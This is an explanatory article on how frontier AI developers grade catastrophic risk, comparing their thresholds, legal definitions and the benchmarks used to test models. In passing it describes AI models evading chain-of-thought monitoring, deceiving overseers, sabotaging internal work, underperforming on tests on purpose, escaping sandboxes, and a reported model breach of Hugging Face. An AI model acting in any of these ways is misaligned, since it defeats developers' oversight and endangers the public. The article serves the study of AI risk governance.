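# Grading catastrophic risk in frontier AI models: risk levels, the tests behind them and their limits

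## What a risk level measures

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), assign each model a risk level. Each company uses the level to decide how tightly to guard a model, whether to keep training it, and whether to release it. The levels cover catastrophic harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical systems, or an AI system that its makers can no longer shut down. Other company policies cover bias, toxic language and most everyday misuse.

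Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000 people comes to five expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that is certain to kill five people every year. Few people would treat those two as equivalent, so an assessor of catastrophic risk has to consider likelihood and severity separately as well as their product.

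Neither number means much without a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help or act. A threat model could start with a person with an undergraduate degree in biology who uses the AI model to get past the laboratory steps where beginners usually fail. An assessor can take each step and ask whether the AI model makes a difference there. A claim like "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to assess this way.

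### Four readings of one level

A level such as "high" can describe a model's abilities, its tendencies, the risk it would pose without safeguards, or the risk it poses with them. A safeguard here is any measure that lowers risk, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, access limits, or protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

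An invented case shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose that 20 people a year would seriously attempt a certain kind of poisoning attack, which would kill 1,000 people if it worked. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with textbooks and search engines, and a 1 in 200 chance with the model's full help. The company calls a risk low if the model adds less than one successful attack per century, high if it adds more than one every five years, and medium in between.

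| Reading | What the assessor asks | Finding | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do when someone tries hard to make it? | A version without refusals coaches beginners through every step | High |
| Propensity | What does the model tend to do? | In 10,000 long tasks it never starts on such work unasked | Low |
| Inherent risk | How much harm would follow without safeguards? | One extra attack in about ten years; 98 expected deaths a year | Medium |
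| Residual risk | How much harm remains with safeguards? | Safeguards defeat 98 of 100 attempts to get help; one extra attack in about 500 years; 2 expected deaths a year | Low |

The inherent risk is 20 × (1/200 − 1/10,000), or 0.098 extra attacks a year, and the residual risk is 2% of that. A tenfold rise in the number of would-be attackers would raise the inherent risk to high and the residual risk to medium, even though the model hasn't changed. If someone published a trick that gets past the filters half the time, the residual risk would rise to medium and the other three levels wouldn't change. If a thief copies the weights, the filters stay on the company's servers, so the residual risk from that thief is roughly equal to the inherent risk.

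Frameworks have used more than one of these readings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded a model twice for each kind of harm, before and after mitigations, on the same scale from low to critical. In a made-up sample scorecard, persuasion was medium before mitigations and low after. Release depended only on the second grade, which had to be medium or lower. In the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High and Critical are thresholds of capability, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI could therefore place a model at Critical for cyberattack capability in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* while preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

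Propensity has a smaller place in the 2025 framework. OpenAI defines all three of its main categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI) by ability alone. It considers propensity only in two of the five areas it lists for further research, which are deliberate underperformance on tests and a model undermining its own safeguards. This makes sense because a person who misuses a model supplies the bad intent, so what matters is whether the model is able to help. A model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities when the model itself is the threat, since no person is supplying the intent.

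### Why developers grade capability first

In the invented case, an assessor would have the most trouble finding the number of attackers and their chances of success. Houses burn down often enough for insurers to price the risk, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused with AI. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that strong safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. A company can, however, test what a model can do before releasing it.

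Anthropic gave another reason in a text for the UK's AI safety summit. Developers do not design each ability into a model, so a new one may turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. The company compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a rocket boost. A carmaker in that position would have to look for the boost before working out the accident rate.

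Hardening a company's security takes months, and it has to be finished before the dangerous model exists, because a stolen model comes without its filters. OpenAI's 2023 framework therefore tied the company's security effort to the model's risk grade before mitigations.

A capability grade still depends on assumptions about the world. It usually measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, so the result depends on what those other tools are. OpenAI's 2025 baseline for weapons help is the set of tools available in 2021. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, compared models with search engines and textbooks, and allowed that a model might later drop a level if defences improved or if the dangerous information spread by other routes. It excluded other companies' language models from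 the baseline. Otherwise, each developer could make its own model look harmless by comparing it with its rivals' models.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Severity needs a cut-off, and developers and lawmakers have set very different ones. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

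OpenAI uses a much lower threshold in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks. The two monetary thresholds differ by a factor of at least 200.

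The lower figures match those in California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. There a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident, with a material contribution from a developer's model, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

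- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes harm involving the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

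The list of conduct can matter more than the numbers. If a gang directed a model through each step of a cyberattack and did $5 billion of damage to property, the damage would be far above the threshold. But because humans supervised the attack throughout, on a plain reading it would fall outside the second kind of conduct, and it would not fit the other two either. The attack would also fall short of OpenAI's 2025 definition, because $5 billion is too little damage, even though the threat model clearly includes help to human attackers.

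Anthropic no longer defines catastrophic risk with a number. In 2023 its threshold was nearly the same as OpenAI's current one, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It counted only damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. The company declines to adopt any statutory definition in the policy and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It does keep a benchmark for novel biological and chemical weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

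A low cut-off for what counts as a catastrophe brings more threat models into the assessment and raises the likelihoods, because small disasters are more common than large ones. It may also give the assessor some past cases to learn from. However, it puts more AI models in the top levels, so a top level is a weaker sign that thousands of people could die. A high cut-off reserves the top levels for extreme cases, where evidence is thinnest, and leaves serious harms below it out of the grading. If no number is set, two careful assessors can disagree about whether an event counts and have no written rule to settle it.

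Persuasion, for example, was one of OpenAI's four graded categories in 2023, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's reason, that such risks do not meet its definition of severe harm and its criteria for inclusion. He finds this unconvincing because OpenAI's former top grade for persuasion described content strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest.

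The objection seems right at that extreme, since OpenAI itself called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states in 2023. It is weaker lower down the scale, where a flood of mildly persuasive articles does real harm, but the harm is spread too thinly to be counted in deaths. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a category in the 2026 governance framework, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for it.

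### Where the levels came from

Anthropic introduced the first AI Safety Levels in the policy it published on 19 September 2023. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Strictly speaking, a biosafety level is a set of precautions, and Anthropic meant its own levels in the same way. "ASL-3" referred primarily to a package of safety measures and only loosely to a model that needed them. In practice people used the term for both, until Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and confined the term to safeguards. A level can therefore also refer to the protection around a model, which is a fifth meaning in addition to the four above.

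The analogy with biosafety levels fails at the higher AI levels, which were for systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that scientists have studied. Anthropic admitted that it would have to act on parts of its policy before it could specify the rest.

The idea that a company should promise in advance what it will do if a model shows a given ability came from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals (now METR), helped Anthropic write the policy and published its own outline a few days later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework that had a similar structure but used different terms. It described its estimates of levels and thresholds as speculative. OpenAI dropped the two lowest grades in 2025. In August 2026, with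 models approaching the top grade, it was rewriting the framework, most of which still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The steps of an assessment

In its governance framework OpenAI divides the work into identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether to accept them, and mitigating them. Anthropic requires its periodic risk reports to go from threat models through evidence and mitigations to the leftover risk, and then to weigh that risk against the benefits. Put together, the two give roughly this order:

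1. Choose which catastrophic harms to assess, and write a threat model for each.
2. For each threat model, describe the ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody did anything about it. This is the capability threshold. Then choose tests that would show whether a model is near it.
3. Run the tests, with real effort to draw out the model's best performance, and collect other evidence, such as the judgement of outside experts and reports of incidents.
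4. Decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Where the evidence cannot rule it out, OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed.
5. Put safeguards in place that suit the level, and test whether they work.
6. Estimate the residual risk, in both likelihood and severity.
7. Decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, add safeguards and estimate again, or hold the model back. If it is, write down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would stop holding.

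## The scales that developers use

Each company defines its capability thresholds differently. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of harm. Google has Critical Capability Levels and, since April 2026, a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for some harms. Anthropic lists four situations that call for stronger protection and no longer uses a scale of levels. The thresholds below come from OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

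| Harm | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological one from start to finish without a human | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources, with a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. Critical: helps the same people, with extra expected harm "at severe scale". Both also cover nuclear and radiological threats | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background. Novel weapons: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
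| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No threshold |
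| Automated AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Critical, acceleration: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Critical, automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |
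| A model acting against its developers | No threshold | Tracked: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | People rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Critical (exploratory): can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | No threshold |

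### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI rates a model High if its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if they could open a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". For example, a model is at High if it lets more people make a known poison, and at Critical if it lets an expert design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

OpenAI assigns these levels to a kind of harm only if it judges the harm plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreparable. It credits part of this list to Meta's framework. The scale excludes nuclear weapons, even though OpenAI considers the threat grave, because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

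A model rated High needs strong security while OpenAI is still developing it. If the rating is for biological or cyber capabilities, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in AI research requires only the security. A High rating in cyber capabilities also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or get past monitoring could stop the company from tracking every other risk. This concern stopped being only theoretical in 2026, when, according to Axios, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

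The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that cyberattack is the only category with this extra requirement. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not trigger it. OpenAI lists a broader rule only as a potential response to models that can act for long periods without direction. Under that rule, a High ability in any category would call for a report on misalignment safeguards.

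For models at Critical, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same critique noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found on 7 August that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack. It also reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of writing. Some Astra work already met the new security requirements, but many other tasks were waiting for OpenAI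 to move them to better isolated systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company confirmed the Critical grade on 1 September and released the model two days later.

A partial pause is less than a halt, but OpenAI could reply that the instruction to halt applied only until it had specified adequate controls, and that it was doing so by August. But the 2025 framework contained no Critical standard, so outsiders had nothing written in advance to check those controls against.

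#### Why Low and Medium went

In April 2025 OpenAI cut its scale from four levels to two, explaining in the change log that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the remaining two as thresholds tied to specific commitments. That is mostly fair, because release already depended on the line between Medium and High, which remains as the High threshold.

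thezvi granted that every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but he still regretted the loss. Four grades had let him place models on a scale from 0, for no danger at all, to 4, for a model that nobody should train further. The lower grades also gave some warning. "Below High" now covers a model that can barely help an attacker as well as one that almost qualifies.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 has three tiers, the lowest of which partly restores a level below High. Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattack, and for biological and chemical weapons, repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly. Tier 1 for cyberattack covers everything from help no better than public resources to material assistance with live operations that use known methods, so it is too broad to replace the old warning.

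The same document has tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. At Tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At Tier 2, it can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. At Tier 3, it also outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

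### Google: Critical levels and a lower tier

Google sets a Critical Capability Level by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. It places an alert threshold just before each level, because a model might otherwise cross the level between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

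When a model reaches a Critical level for misuse, Google requires safeguards, an assessment of the residual risk, and a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). An internal governance body must accept the residual risk before external release. These requirements don't cover internal use or further training. For AI research, the requirements also cover high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model automate research or build security infrastructure. No level automatically stops training, but Google must judge the model's weights adequately protected before training continues. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, applies during development.

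For the protection of weights, Google uses a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. It recommends these levels:

- "2+" for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced groups that do not work for a state;
- 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress;
- 4 for a model that can automate AI research, provided the whole industry adopts it.

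Google chooses a model's security level partly by considering who would want to steal it. The people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be skilled enough to break into a well-defended company. States might well want a strong hacking model, but Google expects automated defence to limit the damage and thinks tighter security would slow innovation too much. A thief who stole an automated AI researcher and had enough computing power could soon build something far more dangerous, so Google accepts slower innovation in exchange for tighter security on such a model.

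In a post on version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had narrowed its Critical levels to the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. That left less serious harms with no level of their own. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, called Tracked levels, for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. A model at a Tracked level needs safeguards and a residual risk assessment, but not a safety case. Cyberattack and manipulation have no Tracked level yet.

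Google gives no number of deaths or dollars for either "significant" or "severe" harm, so the boundary between the two tiers is a matter of judgement.

### Anthropic: thresholds without a ladder

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels originally came with lists of required controls, but Anthropic dismantled this structure in stages. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The same revision made a model's ability to copy itself and adapt a "checkpoint" for further testing instead of a trigger for stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 protection.

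In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in groups. This is a basic problem for any scale that uses a single number to cover several harms, because a model can be close to replacing a research team while it is still poor at designing pathogens.

Two months later Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people having unguarded access to a model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely to give them that access than an employee stealing the weights. The reasoning is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier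 to meet, and it shows how much a developer can change what a level means without renaming it.

Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026. Anthropic presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. "ASL-3" remains the name for protections already in use. They include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For non-novel weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

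Developers can adapt an argument to new safeguards, which a fixed list doesn't allow, but an argument is harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company has a listed control in place, whereas Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation.

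Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each threshold, its own plan and its recommendation for the whole industry, and the two can differ considerably. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly RAND level 4, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying paths to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response.

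Anthropic has had the most trouble with the research threshold and has revised its wording twice since February. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, measured in results rather than effort. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold does not count as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend might just continue.

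### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic has replaced a simple grade with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, including any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

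In its report, Anthropic describes its threat models, then states whether it has crossed each relevant threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry, before covering the remaining risk and the benefits. It also reviews safeguards that changed, models used internally since the last report, and goals it missed. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, it must provide additional analysis.

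The missed goals come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements in areas such as security and alignment. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A new public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis before the next report.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Anthropic may redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are too heavy for an outsider to judge the conclusions. A model could therefore pass both weapons thresholds without triggering compulsory review, however much text Anthropic removed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust,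 part of Anthropic's governance structure, can still request a review.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do, which is the disputed part of the rewrite. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

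Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build safeguards while three careless ones continue, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest systems. The world may then end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

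The charge that Anthropic broke its promise has some merit. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep while no model is very dangerous. It matters most when keeping it means falling behind a rival, and Anthropic withdrew the unconditional version because it might face that choice. In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. It also kept some commitments to delay that depend on what its competitors do, and in April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances too.

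The collective-action argument is also stronger for some threats than for others. A pause by Anthropic prevents little harm if a would-be poisoner can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. But a pause does reduce the risk of Anthropic's own model sabotaging work inside the company, whatever rivals do, even though their models may pose a similar risk.

GovAI cautiously sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The research organisation thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In GovAI's view, whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic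 carries it out and how other companies react. The argument about honesty is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken its old promise under pressure, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

### Schemes built on other lines

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies share many elements, including conditions for halting development and plans to test models' full capabilities. The risk scales differ more from one developer to another.

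Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 that uses two lines to separate three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone routinely, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both. The assessment considers the model's abilities, the source of the threat and the setting in which people use the model. A model's zone can therefore change with the setting, whereas its capability level on OpenAI's scale stays the same.

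Meta's February 2025 framework had moderate, high and critical risk levels. Meta reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk it could not mitigate in the planned deployment. Because of the word "uniquely", a Meta model might not qualify as critical if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability.

Microsoft's framework of the same month used four grades from low to critical, similar to the scale OpenAI was about to abandon. Amazon set one critical threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

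In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, took a more unusual approach and set numerical limits on how its finished systems behave. Under one limit, a system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. This is easy to check, but it measures the safeguards rather than what the model is able to do, so a weak model and a very dangerous one could get the same passing score.

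### The same ability at different levels

The six hypothetical cases below show how the same facts would be classified under each of the three main scales. The classifications are based on the wording of the thresholds, and a company's own assessors might decide otherwise.

| Case | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model coaches a biology graduate through making a known agent that could kill tens of thousands | High | Critical | Non-novel weapons |
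| It gives the same help with an agent that could kill about a hundred | Unclear: the threshold fits, but the harm falls below OpenAI's definition of severe | Probably Tracked | Probably none |
| Connected to laboratory equipment, it makes a known, regulated pathogen without human help | Critical | Critical | Non-novel weapons |
| It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own | Critical | Critical | None |
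| AI progress runs at three times its 2024 speed because of automation, and is still accelerating | High, unless the model is already a superhuman researcher | Critical (acceleration) | Automated research |
| AI makes every researcher far more productive, but overall progress stays level because other gains dry up | High | None | None |

The word "Critical" causes much of the confusion. Google's Critical level for weapons starts when a model can help people of modest means, which is close to OpenAI's High. Google has no higher level for weapons or cyberattack, so a model that just reaches the threshold gets the same label as one that goes far beyond it. In the third case, OpenAI raises its grade because the model works without a human. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold depends on novelty, so a model that fully automated the production of a known pathogen would not cross it.

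OpenAI's High level for research depends on how much help each researcher gets, so it can apply even if the company as a whole moves no faster. Google's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubling test both depend on the speed of progress. Anthropic's test requires progress at twice the old speed, while OpenAI's Critical test requires five times the old speed, so a threefold speedup would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's.

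Companies also measure uplift from different starting points. For its misuse levels, Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. OpenAI's baseline for known weapons, 2021, is similar. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a chatbot could already give in 2023 would therefore count as uplift under Google's and OpenAI's baselines, but not under Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons.

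Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model capable of some subterfuge might not cross the threshold while answering customers' questions, but could cross it once Anthropic relies on the model to train and test its successor. Google's Tracked level for stealth would apply in both situations, because it depends on the model's abilities.

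## Turning a level into a test with a threshold

No company can directly test a model against OpenAI's High threshold for weapons, because that would mean letting novices try to make a known biological or chemical agent with the model's help. Developers instead use a series of substitutes for that test, ending in a number such as the share of laboratory questions the model answers correctly, and compare that number with a pass mark.

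### From threat model to pass mark

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out such a chain for biology. The threat model is a novice who wants to make a known biological agent. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for such people today is learning to work in a wet lab, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down). As a stand-in for those skills, it chose questions about laboratory work, many of them about experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists answered questions from the same sets, and OpenAI used their scores to set its indicative thresholds. It treats a model's reaching these thresholds as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

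| Test | What the model has to do | Who set the baseline | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Pick every true statement, and no false one, from a list of four to ten | 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1% | 31%, roughly the experts' 80th percentile |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | Explain how to fix a published protocol that contains a serious error | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54%, the 80th percentile |
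| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | Pick one of four answers | Experts as a group, using their most common answer to each question | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Find the error in an unpublished protocol that a scientist has personally used | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4%, the 80th percentile |

A score at the 80th percentile is one that only a fifth of the experts beat. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI chooses indicative thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to change them after seeing a model's score. Automated tests like these take few enough resources to run on every major release. The company checks them with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies with human participants, and an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. A score above the threshold therefore leads to a judgement about the level but doesn't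 determine the level by itself.

### What each substitution loses

The choice of obstacle is an informed guess. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also picks laboratory troubleshooting, because a model good at it could lower the barrier for unskilled attackers, but this too relies on a hypothesis about who would benefit. If most novices actually fail because they can't get the materials, a model could score very well on these tests and add little danger. The tests would also miss the danger added by a model that was good at getting materials.

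Answering questions also differs from doing laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a virology test of this kind does not directly assess whether a model is willing to help, whether anyone could carry out the work, or how much a user would improve. The questions also give the model an expert's clear account of the failed experiment, whereas a novice would first have to notice what went wrong and describe it.

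The format of the questions also affects the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and other work in which reordering the answers changed accuracy by 13% to 75%. A would-be attacker has no list of answers to choose from, so OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA as short-answer questions to make it harder and more realistic.

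An expert-level pass mark is not necessarily cautious, because the High threshold is about novices. A model that matched the average virologist would score 22% on the virology test and miss the 31% mark, yet an average virologist available day and night could greatly help a beginner. An expert-level mark can also be inexact. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two people could change it. The 80% mark for the tacit-knowledge test comes from the experts' most common answers, and a group vote like this usually scores higher than most of its members.

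Readers often can't tell how good a human baseline is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how the developers recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the model's. Tests of models that read images would fall well short of that standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 of them and found that only 49 had a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people.

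### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. That effort is called elicitation, and OpenAI aims to match it to what the attacker in the threat model could manage. Testers can use a helpful-only model, which complies with requests that the released version refuses. They can give it tools such as a web browser and improve its scaffold, which is the software that passes the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. They can also allow longer runs, more attempts or further training. Researchers have measured how much most of these methods improve performance, and the gains vary enormously.

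#### Longer runs

A run's length is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far larger token budgets than usual. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the team used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by 11.9 points. Scores rose by only 0.3 points on a medical test, and by 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software tests.

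The software gains are small partly because of where the researchers started counting, since developers already run those tests with up to 7 or 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

In cybersecurity the effect is large. AISI describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An attacker can easily afford the larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average 50-million-token run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The costs add up for evaluators, who need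 many tasks and several runs of each.

#### Repeated attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. Scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told whether each answer was right gained 25.2 points, while models that were not told gained 9.3. The scoring is generous because a model got credit for any correct submission, even if it later switched to a wrong one.

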